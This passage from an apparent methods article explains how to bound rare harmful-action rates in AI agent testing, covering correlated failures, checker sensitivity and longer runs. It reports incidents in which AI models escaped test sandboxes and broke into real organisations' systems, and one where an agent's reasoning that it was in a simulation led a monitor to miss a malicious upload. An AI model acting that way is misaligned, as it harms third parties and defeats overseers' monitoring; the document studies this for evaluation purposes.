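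A run this long also has far more than 40 steps, so what the tester should carry over depends on how long failures last. If failures come in bursts of a fixed length, the tester should carry over the number of failing steps. If they continue until the episode ends, the tester should carry over the share of steps that fail, b/m. The AISI figures aren't enough for the second calculation, because the published counts do not include steps per run.

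Other incident records are coarser still. The AI Incident Database files all 19 actions as one incident, *Incident 1633*, which works for tracking harm but not for estimating b. Incident records also favour long failures, because people can only report failures they notice. AISI noticed this one through unusual network traffic, then reviewed all 122 runs, so its count is less affected than a typical news report. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has also scanned about 40,000 of its earlier transcripts. Counts of failing steps per run from a systematic search like that would be more useful than any figure available now.

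### Collections of runs with labelled steps

Some researchers publish agent runs in which annotators have marked each risky step, which removes the problem with units. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 such runs, with an average of 24 steps. The annotators marked 978 risky steps in the 430 unsafe runs, so b is 2.3. If failing runs in the running example have the same number of failing steps, the bound on p is 0.034%. If they instead have the same share of failing steps, which is 9.5% assuming that the unsafe runs are about as long as the average run, the bound is 0.057%.

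Neither figure is good evidence of how real agents fail. Wang and colleagues made 400 of the 430 unsafe runs by taking a safe run and having a model rewrite it with failures at one to three chosen points. An average slightly above two is roughly what this method should produce. The other 30 reconstruct patterns that the researchers found in audits of office agents. A step count from those alone would be more informative, although 30 is a small number. The researchers also selected the collection for risk, so 72% of the runs are unsafe. By the argument above, a ρ calculated from it would be too low for a setting where failures are rare. Wang and colleagues also discarded any synthetic run that the three annotators did not all accept, which may have removed the messier failures.

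Wang and colleagues used the collection to test whether language models could find the risky steps, counting an answer as correct if it fell within three steps of the right one. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed steps and false alarms, the best models scored about 60 and trained people about 90. Several of the same models were much better at deciding whether a run was unsafe at all. An automated checker that is good enough to bound θ may therefore still give a poor estimate of b. A tester who needs b should have people label the failing episodes, which takes little work when there are only a few.

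### Correlations that measure something else

A published "intraclass correlation for agents" may not be the ρ in these formulas. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on the same questions, mostly 64 times each. They report values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. Their clusters are questions, and the members of each cluster are separate runs. A high value means an agent that answers a question correctly once will probably do so again. It does not measure whether a harmful step 12 makes a harmful step 13 more likely, and it is based on right and wrong answers, which are both common.

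A tester who used 0.5 from this range would get a bound of 0.31% on p. That happens to be cautious, but a borrowed value can also make the bound too low. The largest design effect in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, 1.15, describes successive runs, and applying it to steps would give a bound of 0.017%, barely above the bound for independent steps. Before borrowing a value, a tester should check what the clusters and their members were in the source study and what counted as a failure.

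### Which value to report

How many failing episodes would justify a value of b well below 40? The rule of three gives an answer if the tester applies it a second time. Suppose that F failing episodes are available, from an agent that the tester has good reason to think fails in the same way, and each has exactly one failing step. Longer failures could still exist. The data are least informative about a mixture in which most failing episodes have one failing step and a few have 40, and at 95% confidence the share of long ones could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/F). The highest plausible b is therefore

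b_U = 1 + 39 × [1 − 0.05^(1/F)].

| Failing episodes, each with one failing step | Highest plausible b | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.60% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 0.17% |
| 30 | 4.7 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.03% |

Ten failing episodes, the number in the AISI incident, are too few to support b = 1.9 as a cautious value, even if each had only one failing step. The bounds in the table also combine two 95% confidence statements, so they hold with only 90% confidence. Using 97.5% confidence for each restores 95% overall and raises the bound for 30 failing episodes from 0.07% to 0.10%.

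Because most of the evidence is weak, a report on a clean test should show the bound for ρ = 0, for the best-supported value and for ρ = 1. It should base its claim on ρ = 1 unless there is good evidence for the middle value. That evidence would be a few dozen failing episodes from the same agent or a close relative, with similar failures and with steps counted as in the clean test. The estimate should also hold when the worst episode is removed. For the running example, with the AISI count as the middle value, the report would show these figures.

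| Assumption | Basis | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (b = 1) | None, since a shared task and context make some clustering almost certain | 0.015% |
| b = 1.9 | Ten runs of other models in one cyber-security exercise, counted in actions | 0.028% |
| ρ = 1 (b = 40) | The clean record alone, if failing episodes run no longer than average | 0.60% |

The middle row has no evidence about the agent under test, so the claim should be that p is at most 0.6%.

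## Checking the episode count: shared causes and missed failures

The bound 3/N holds only if the N episodes are independent and the checker detects the failures in them. A clean record doesn't show that either condition is met. Even after a full reset, episodes can pass or fail together because they share a task, a test environment or a channel for messages. A checker can also pass an episode that went badly wrong. Either problem can make the 0.6% bound in the running example several times larger.

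### Repeated runs of one task

Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers often run each task several times. Suppose the 500 episodes are 50 tasks run ten times each, always from a fresh start. A task that leads the agent to take a harmful shortcut will probably produce failures in several of its ten runs, while a harmless task will produce ten clean runs. The later clean runs add little information to the earlier ones.

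The design effect can take account of this. Let k be the number of episodes per task. Let ρ_e be the correlation between two steps of the same episode, which earlier sections called ρ, and let ρ_t be the correlation between two steps from different episodes of the same task. Each step shares its episode with m − 1 others and its task with a further m(k − 1). Adding up the covariances, as for the two-level design effect, gives

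design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ_e + m(k − 1)ρ_t.

Rutterford and colleagues list the same formula for three-level medical trials. In the example, m − 1 is 39 and m(k − 1) is 360, so a ρ_t of 0.01 inflates the variance about as much as a ρ_e of 0.1.

For the per-episode rate θ, each episode is a single observation that either contains a failure or doesn't. Setting m = 1 reduces the formula to 1 + (k − 1)ρ_t, where ρ_t is now the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes of the same task. When failures are rare, ρ_t is roughly the probability that a second run of a task fails given that the first one did. The argument that Kish's formula is safe for a clean record still holds with tasks in place of episodes.

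| ρ_t between episodes of one task | Design effect | Effective number of episodes | 95% upper bound on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 135 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 5.8% |

A value of ρ_t measured on whole episodes has to be converted to a step-level value before it is used in the step-level formula. Suppose a failing episode has 4.9 failing steps out of 40, and after one run of a task fails, a second run fails 30% of the time. Each step of the second run then fails with probability 0.3 × 4.9/40, or 3.7%, so the step-level ρ_t is 0.037. With ρ_e = 0.1, the design effect is 18.1 and the bound on p is 0.27%. Using 0.3 instead would give a design effect of 113 and a bound of 1.7%.

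The last term can be large even when steps within an episode look independent. Suppose a safeguard ends each episode at the first harmful action, and every run of a dangerous task includes one. No episode has two failing steps, so ρ_e is about zero. But the step-level ρ_t is 1/40, which makes the design effect 10 and the bound on p 0.15%, compared with 0.015% if steps were independent.

Published correlations between repeated runs of one question are the right kind of evidence for ρ_t, though not for the correlation between steps within an episode. Mustahsan and colleagues' values on the GAIA benchmark, 0.304 to 0.774, would put the bound on θ between 2.2% and 4.7%. But those values describe right and wrong answers, and a rare harmful act may recur more or less reliably than a wrong answer. Testers can also estimate ρ_t from minor failures in their own test, using the estimator for ρ with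 tasks as the clusters and episodes as the members. Without such evidence, they should count tasks and report 5.8%.

### When the tasks are the whole target

The correction for repeated tasks depends on which tasks the claim covers. If users will bring their own tasks, the 50 test tasks are a sample from a larger population. That sample may have missed the dangerous tasks by chance, and rerunning the harmless ones won't reveal them. The bound is then between 0.6% and 5.8%, depending on ρ_t.

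If the agent will only ever do those 50 jobs, such as 50 scheduled maintenance scripts at one company, there are no untested tasks. Each job has its own fixed failure rate, and the 500 runs are independent given those rates. The 0.6% bound therefore holds for the average failure rate over the 50 jobs, even if the rates differ, but not for each job individually. Ten clean runs of one job bound its failure rate at only 26%. If that job makes up half of the agent's real workload, the bound on the agent's overall failure rate in use is about 13%.

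A benchmark score can also simply describe what happened. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that a fixed benchmark's scores are not random once all the outcomes are known. "No failures in 500 episodes" needs no error bar if it describes only those episodes. The uncertainty comes from using the record to predict new runs or new tasks. For instance, UK AISI's 122 runs of one challenge are a decent sample of behaviour in that challenge, but they count as a single trial for a claim about cyber-security challenges in general.

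Different tasks can also resemble one another. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly found a difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit cut this to 3.5%. Scenarios generated from templates have the same problem, since fifty scenarios built from five templates may be closer to five independent tasks than to fifty.

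*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recommend the right repair when a sensor rule on a chiller, boiler or other machine raises an alert. The benchmark includes 5,180 multiple-choice questions generated from only 118 rules written by engineers, about 44 per rule. The paper reports a mean intraclass correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule. The design effect is then about 40, so the 5,180 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

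That figure may be too pessimistic, because other results from De Silva and colleagues imply a lower correlation. Within-rule accuracy has an average standard deviation of 0.222 across rules. At an accuracy of about 75%, that spread implies a correlation of roughly 0.24 between two questions from the same rule. When they recalculated their confidence intervals with the rule as the unit, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones. Width grows with the square root of the design effect, so this implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500. The 0.896 may be higher because it measures how reliably 44 questions together rank a rule, which is always higher than the correlation between two of them.

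If there were no failures, using a count of 130 instead of 500 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to 2.3%. By either count, most of the 5,180 questions add little new information.

### A shared test environment

Episodes on unrelated tasks can share a cause if they run in the same environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber-security test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

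The six runs make up three incidents. Four were runs of one exercise, and they attacked the same company because its name matched that of the exercise's fictional target. The other two runs each belonged to a different exercise and harmed a different organisation. Three models were involved. One outside partner had built the environments for all six runs. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

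As shown earlier, the design effect for rare failures is the average number of failures per cluster, with each cluster weighted by its number of failures. If the clusters are exercises, this gives (4 × 4 + 1 + 1)/6, or 3. If they are partners, all six failures fall in one cluster and the design effect is 6. The 141,006 runs would then be equivalent to about 47,000 independent runs when clustered by exercise, or 23,500 when clustered by partner. Six failures are too few to estimate either design effect well, and more runs in the same faulty environments would probably have raised both.

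The open connection was part of the environment, so repeating an exercise in a properly sealed environment would never have exposed it. Testers should count environments rather than episodes when they make a claim about new environments. If the 500 episodes of the running example all ran in five environments, and all five were clean, the upper bound on the share of environments that allow a failure would be 45%.

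Fresh containers did not fully separate the runs either. Anthropic reported in a September follow-up assessment that the model attacking the company with the matching name found accounts such as "ctf@example.com" already in the company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created them. Resetting a container does not undo changes to outside systems, so when several runs can reach the same real system, one run can change what the next one finds.

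A smaller sample of the same runs could easily have missed the problem. If a reviewer had drawn 10,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of drawing none of the six affected ones would have been

(1 − 10,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 64%.

The reviewer would have reported an upper bound of 0.03%, which would have been correct, since the true share was 0.0043%, or one run in 23,500. But the reviewer would have had no indication that a partner's environments were connected to the internet, or that the next exercise with an unlucky company name might lead to another attack.

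### Agents that exchange messages

If agents running at the same time can exchange messages, one agent's discovery or bad idea can reach many others, and one agent's warning can stop several from failing. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident acted together, so they were not separate trials.

A group of agents that can communicate should be counted as one trial. If the 500 episodes ran in 20 batches of 25 agents, and each batch shared a message board, there would be only 20 independent trials and the bound would be 14% per batch. If all 500 shared one board, the test would be a single trial. Testers should also look for unintended channels, such as a shared code repository or a package server that every sandbox can write to. In all four of the incidents that Anthropic had found by September, a single instance worked alone and made no attempt to coordinate with others, so message-passing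 does not explain why those failures clustered.

### Dividing by the checker's sensitivity

All these corrections assume that someone would have noticed a failure. Before the July review, the 141,006 runs would have looked clean. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.0021% on the failure rate, but the review found that twice that share of runs were affected. Some of the affected runs dated back to April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions.

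The correction for missed failures is simple if the checker's sensitivity, s, is known. A random episode contains a failure with probability θ, and the checker flags such an episode with probability s. The checker therefore flags at least a share θs of all episodes, and false alarms can only add to this. The probability that none of N independent episodes gets a flag is at most

(1 − θs)^N.

A clean record at 95% confidence then puts the earlier per-episode bound, θ_U, on θs rather than on θ. Dividing by s gives

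θ ≤ θ_U/s.

The bound doubles if the checker catches half of all failing episodes, and there is no bound if it catches none. If people review the flags and dismiss false alarms, s must be the fraction of failing episodes still counted as failures after review, since a reviewer can wrongly dismiss a real failure.

Testers can estimate s by giving the checker records with planted failures and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 of 50, dividing 0.6% by 0.9 gives 0.66%, but this ignores the uncertainty in the 90% estimate. A cautious tester needs an upper bound for θs and a lower bound for s. Allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong keeps the chance that at least one is wrong to at most 5%.

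At 97.5% confidence, 500 clean episodes give an upper bound of 0.735% on θs. The 45 catches in 50 attempts give an exact lower limit of 78.2% on s. The upper bound on θ is therefore 0.735%/0.782, or 0.94%. The table repeats the calculation for other results.

| Planted failures caught | Lower limit on s (97.5% confidence) | Upper bound on θ (95% overall) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 92.9% | 0.79% |
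| 90 of 100 | 82.4% | 0.89% |
| 45 of 50 | 78.2% | 0.94% |
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% | 1.3% |
| 25 of 50 | 35.5% | 2.1% |

The corrections for shared causes and missed failures multiply. If the 500 episodes are 50 tasks run ten times each with ρ_t = 0.3, the clean record is equivalent to 135 independent episodes, and the 97.5% bound on θs is 2.7%. If 45 of 50 planted failures are also caught, the bound on θ is 3.4%, almost six times the original 0.6%.

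Planted failures can be correlated too. If the 50 consist of ten scenarios with five variations each, and the checker catches or misses all the variations of a scenario together, then catching 45 of 50 is only as much evidence as catching 9 of 10, and the bound rises from 0.94% to 1.3%. Writing 50 different failures is more work than varying ten, but it's probably worth it, because a weak estimate of s raises the bound no matter how many clean episodes the test has.

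### Runs that the checker never saw

A checker can also miss failures because the records never reach it. Anthropic reported in September that the AI agent it used to find the relevant runs for its July scan had overlooked some with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. That brought the total to seven runs, again all in environments from the same partner. The N in the formula should include only episodes that the checker examined. The omitted episodes may not resemble the rest, so testers can't assume that they are equally clean.

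The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search caught all four known cases, which is reassuring, but at 95% confidence this only supports a sensitivity of at least 47%, since 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47. Even that bound assumes the four are independent test cases. The people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like, so the result is closer to a check that the search works at all than to a measurement of how much it misses.

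### Asking the same checker again

To catch more failures, a tester might run the checker several times on each episode and look closely at any episode it flags even once. But a model that misreads an episode once is likely to misread it again, so five passes would probably miss more than the 0.001% of failures they would miss if each pass independently missed 10%.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item. They asked seven openly available models whether an answer to a question agreed with a reference answer, and repeated each query ten times, for 52,500 judgments in total. In the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93. By Kish's formula, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and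 1.81 independent ones. More queries would hardly have helped, because repeated judgments of one item can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is at most two for these values.

As a rough illustration, suppose a checker misses 10% of failures on one pass, and the correlation between passes is 0.8. Under the beta-binomial model, 6.5% of failures get past all five passes, so sensitivity rises only from 90% to 93.5%. Five independent passes would raise it to 99.999%.

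The models in this experiment had at most 32 billion parameters, and they compared answers rather than looking for harm in agent records. Larger checkers may be less consistent in their mistakes, although Zhang and Martinez saw no clear relation between correlation and size among their seven models. They also asked the models to rate how difficult each item was. The ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variation for four of the six models they could compare, so a checker's own difficulty ratings are a poor guide to where it will fail.

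Majority voting can make a checker worse. If it catches one kind of failure only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent passes catches it 32% of the time. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting pushes each accuracy further from 50%. Using several different models may help more, but they can also miss the same failures. In an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, the verdicts of three AI judges were clearly dependent even among runs with the same true outcome and similar length. Two of the judges shared an underlying model.

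### Sensitivity depends on the episode

In the formula θ ≤ θ_U/s, s is the average sensitivity over the failing episodes that the agent would actually produce. Testers measure sensitivity on planted failures, where it can be very different. Ameur and colleagues illustrate the problem with public records of web-browsing agents. Three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the truly successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. These figures are not values of s, because the judges were looking for success, but they suggest that a judge's accuracy on short runs may not carry over to long ones. Ameur and colleagues took the figures from an earlier analysis that they did not rerun, and they warn that length alone may not explain the drop.

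Suppose a checker catches 90% of failures in short episodes and 45% in long ones. If testers plant failures only in short episodes but the agent fails only in long ones, the reported bound is half what it should be. This is quite plausible for agents, because planted failures are easier to write for short episodes and real failing episodes may run longer than average.

Estimating sensitivity separately for every kind of episode takes many labels. In one simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided episodes into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and relied on a group only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. The groups that met this standard covered 21% of the episodes of interest with 600 labelled episodes and 81% with 4,800. A tester with a few dozen planted failures could instead spread them over short, medium and long episodes and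 use the lowest of the three sensitivities.

An agent's own reasoning can also lower a monitor's sensitivity. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reads records after the runs have ended, on the first three incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the reasoning was removed, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

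Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss failures. In another of the incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and wrote about the harm. The monitor flagged that run when it could see the reasoning, but not when it saw only the actions. A monitor that checked every run both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents. Checking a run in two different ways is probably more useful than repeating the same check several times, though three incidents are too few to show how much more.

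A planted record in which the agent deletes a database for no stated reason is easy to flag. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning the agent gave for continuing also misled the monitor, so real failures may be harder to catch than planted ones. Testers can reduce this gap by planting failures that come with plausible excuses, ideally adapted from real incidents.

### Human audits of a random sample

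Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of episodes, without relying on the automated checker, whenever the budget allows. If testers choose each episode for audit with a known probability, they can combine the human labels with the automated verdicts to get an unbiased estimate of the success rate, even if the model that predicts the remaining labels is wrong. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, auditing 12% of episodes kept the average error at about two percentage points, regardless of how many labels were used to calibrate the judge.

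An error of two percentage points is small for ranking agents by how often they complete tasks, which was the intended use, but it is more than three times the 0.6% that the running example tries to establish. If reviewers read a random 12% of the 500 episodes and found no failures, those 60 clean episodes would bound θ at 4.9% on their own. The reviewers would also learn little about the checker's sensitivity, because a random sample of 60 will probably contain no failures that the checker could have missed. To support 0.6% without the checker, they would have to read all 500 episodes, and the bound would then depend on how reliably they catch failures.

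## Applying the bound to longer runs and repeated use

The 0.6% bound applies to one fresh 40-step episode of the kind tested. In use, an agent may work for ten times as many steps, handle a thousand tasks, or attempt the same goal repeatedly. Drawing conclusions about any of these cases from the clean test record requires further assumptions.

### Longer and shorter episodes

If steps are independent, an episode of L steps is clean with the probability of a clean 40-step episode raised to the power L/40. The upper bound on its chance of containing a failure is then

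1 − (1 − θ_U)^(L/40),

which is 5.8% for 400 steps and 0.06% for 4. At the other extreme, the fault is present when the episode starts and shows at step 1. Such an episode fails immediately or never, so its length makes no difference and the bound is 0.6% for 4, 40 and 400 steps alike.

The middle three rows of the table show patterns between these extremes, where some episodes have a constant chance of failure at each step and the rest never fail. Every pattern in the table has the same 5% chance of passing the 500-episode test, so the test cannot distinguish them.

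| Pattern of failure | 4 steps | 40 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, same rate in every episode | 0.06% | 0.60% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% per step in 15% of episodes | 0.06% | 0.60% | 5.0% |
| 1% per step in 1.8% of episodes | 0.07% | 0.60% | 1.8% |
| 10% per step in 0.6% of episodes | 0.21% | 0.60% | 0.61% |
| Fault present from the start | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |

Independent steps give a higher risk than correlated steps at 400 steps and a lower risk at 4. This holds whenever steps are exchangeable and the sequence could continue indefinitely, so that each episode has a hidden failure rate q, as in the worst-case calculation for ρ. Let X = (1 − q)^40, the chance that an episode with hidden rate q has 40 clean steps. The mean of X over all episodes is 1 − θ, and the chance that an episode of L steps is clean is the mean of X^(L/40).

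If L is above 40, the exponent is above 1 and the function x^(L/40) curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality,

mean of X^(L/40) ≥ (mean of X)^(L/40) = (1 − θ)^(L/40).

A long episode is therefore at least as likely to be clean as the independence formula predicts, so the formula overstates the risk. If L is below 40, the exponent is below 1, which makes the function concave and reverses the inequality. The formula then understates the risk.

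The reason is selection, since an episode that gets through 40 clean steps is probably one of the safer ones. Its next 360 steps therefore carry less risk per step than the first 40 did. Serial correlation that fades has the same effect, but smaller. In the Klotz model with λ = 0.5, the 400-step bound is 5.7%.

For exchangeable steps, 5.8% is thus a valid 95% bound at 400 steps. Independent steps would reach this bound, so testers cannot lower it without evidence about correlation. For 4 steps, the formula gives 0.06%, which is unsafe, and the bound stays at 0.6%. Testers also cannot cut the 500 episodes into 5,000 four-step pieces and count each as a short episode. Only 500 of those pieces begin at a fresh start, and a fault present from the start would show in the first piece of an episode or not at all.

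*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of average for a chain of steps that share the hidden state of a session. In its example, an agent buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking delivery. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. If the failures all came from the 10% of sessions with stale supplier data, the purchase would succeed 90% of the time. As the chain grows, its chance of success falls towards the share of sessions in which no step can fail. This is why the risk in the third row of the table levels off at 1.8%. A clean test of 40-step episodes cannot show where the risk levels off, or whether it does so below 100%.

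### Why per-step rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an agent's task has two steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, multiplying the rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which a single toss of a fair coin decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds 50% of the time in all three cases, so the per-step rates alone don't determine how often the task succeeds.

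The second version of the coin example also shows why the Jensen proof needs a sequence that could continue indefinitely. The two steps are exchangeable, since swapping them changes no probability. But they always have opposite results, and a third step couldn't differ from both. No hidden rate can therefore produce this pattern, and the independence formula understates the risk.

This exception hardly matters when failures are rare. A 400-step episode consists of ten 40-step stretches. If no later stretch is more likely to contain a failure than the first, the chance of at least one failure in the episode is at most ten times 0.597%, or 6.0%, whatever the correlation. A tester who doubts that the steps are exchangeable can therefore quote 6.0% instead of 5.8%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds that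 hold under any correlation for a monitor that approves or blocks tool calls, because assuming independence can severely understate the risk of a chain of calls.

There is an exact product, but it uses different rates. Let h_t be the chance that step t fails given that every earlier step was clean. Survival analysts call this the hazard. For any pattern of dependence,

P(clean episode) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_L).

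Multiplying ordinary per-step rates incorrectly replaces h_t with the overall failure rate at step t, which includes episodes that had already failed. If failures cluster, the overall rate is higher than the hazard h_t, and the product overstates the risk.

Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. For both models tested, multiplying the ordinary per-step success rates understated the chance of a clean run at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of linked questions, where the model does not act on an environment, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and the interval for that correlation barely excluded zero.

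### If the risk rises late in a run

The 500 episodes give evidence only about h_1 to h_40. The 5.8% and 6.0% figures both rest on the assumption that later steps are no riskier, which a clean 40-step record cannot test. Suppose an agent's context fills up at about step 150, and the software then replaces the older text with a summary that omits the user's instruction to leave the live database alone. If the agent always breaks the instruction soon afterwards, it will pass every 40-step test and fail in every 400-step episode. Without an assumption about later steps, the upper bound for 400 steps is 100%.

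A tester can at least show how the bound depends on that assumption. If the average hazard over steps 41 to 400 is r times the average over the first 40, those 360 steps count as 9r more episodes, and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − θ_U)^(1 + 9r).

| Average hazard after step 40, relative to the first 40 steps | 95% upper bound for a 400-step episode |
|---|---|
| The same | 5.8% |
| Twice as high | 11% |
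| Five times as high | 24% |
| Ten times as high | 42% |

Running long episodes removes the need for the assumption. The same 20,000 steps, run as 50 clean episodes of 400 steps each, bound the 400-step failure rate at 5.8%, no matter how the hazard changes during an episode.

Most of the evidence on whether agents' hazards rise in practice is about agents that fail to finish a task, which is much more common than doing harm. It usually measures a task by the time a person would need for it, as in the data published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time, so that its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Later analyses, including one by Ord in 2026, fitted more flexible curves and concluded that the hazard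 falls as a task goes on.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The agent soon fails the hard ones, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. The hazard therefore appears to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. This is the same selection effect as in the Jensen proof.

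Repeated runs of the same task can get around this problem. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task is harder, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao made this comparison with METR's records. One version used only pairs of runs from different batches, to avoid counting accidental similarities between runs that started together. This version pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five leading models with enough data in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only those tasks in the newer release that people had been timed on, the result was not clear for any of ten models. Neither release gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

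The result depends on several assumptions that Zhao could not check, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, the data would look the same even with a constant hazard. Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths, which would separate the two explanations.

The median estimate for leading models in the newer release implies that accumulated risk grows roughly with the square of task length. If harmful steps followed that pattern, ten times the length would mean a hundred times the accumulated risk, and the bound for a 400-step episode would be 45%. There is no direct evidence that rare harmful acts follow the same pattern as ordinary task failures, or that risk accumulates over steps as it does over minutes of human work, so the 45% figure is a reason to test long episodes,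 not an estimate of their risk.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models on tasks of increasing length, gives mixed evidence. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Compounding that rate over tasks about four times as long predicts 33.0% success, but the model achieved 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, since an agent that makes a wrong tool call tends to persist with it. That explanation seems doubtful because the compounding formula counts a task as failed at its first error, so later errors cannot lower the prediction, and by Jensen's inequality a shared cause would leave success above 33.0%. A failure rate that rises during the task, or long tasks that are harder at every step, would fit the result better. Across all ten models, average success fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while compounding the average would predict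 34%. An average over such different models is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Qwen3's steep decline was not typical.

In the same study, the share of episodes that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Long tasks were apparently harder from the beginning. If the same holds for harmful acts, a clean 40-step record does not bound the risk even in the first 40 steps of a 400-step task.

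Early faults in failed runs are not enough to show that the hazard is higher at early steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. Because every run in the sample failed, the study does not measure how many runs reached a given step without a fault. A high constant hazard would also produce early faults. With a 10% chance of a fault at each step of a 33-step run, the median first fault among failing runs comes about a fifth of the way through.

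Their measurements of delay are more useful here. The median gap between the fault and its visible result was 67% of the run's length. In one public record they describe, an agent could not find a colleague on the company chat, so it renamed the account it was using to that colleague's name. It sent its question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. If testers stop every episode at step 40, they may record an episode as clean when the fault has occurred but the harm has not. Each of the 500 episodes should therefore run until the agent finishes. Stopping them early provides little evidence about the steps that would have followed.

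Testers can look for a trend in their own minor failures. For each step number, they take the episodes that were clean until then and calculate the share that fail at that step, which is called the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a regression to estimate the hazard of an agent first making a claim that ends its episode. The regression has a separate term for each step number, so the hazard can rise or fall freely over the 20 steps of an episode. In the running example, a rise between steps 1 and 40 would be a good reason to distrust the 5.8%. A flat hazard over those steps would be mildly reassuring, but a problem could still start at step 150.

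### Many episodes

Suppose the agent will carry out 1,000 tasks, each a fresh 40-step episode like those in the test. If the true failure rate equals the bound, 500 episodes have a 5% chance of all being clean, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 0.05², or 0.25%. The probability that at least one episode fails is then 99.75%.

The chance of at least one failure in n episodes is at most 1 − 0.05^(n/500), which is 5.8% for 10 episodes, 45% for 100 and 95% for 500. So an agent used for as many episodes as its developer tested it on could have up to a 95% chance of failing at least once. To get the bound below 5% for 1,000 episodes of use, the developer would need about 58,000 clean test episodes.

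The 99.75% figure assumes the failure rate equals the bound, so it is not a forecast. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes is only about 10%.

A forecast needs a prior. With the uniform prior, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is the average of (1 − θ)^n over all θ from 0 to 100%, or 1/(n + 1). The probability that the next 1,000 are clean, given that the first 500 were, is therefore

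(1/1,501) / (1/501) = 501/1,501 ≈ 33%.

The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes is about 67%. Under the same prior, the chance that the next single episode fails is 1/502, or 0.2%. Compounding that 0.2% over 1,000 episodes would give 86%, which is too high because θ is unknown but the same for every episode. If the first few hundred episodes in use are clean, θ is probably low and the rest are safer too. Jensen's inequality applies here, with the unknown θ as the hidden rate.

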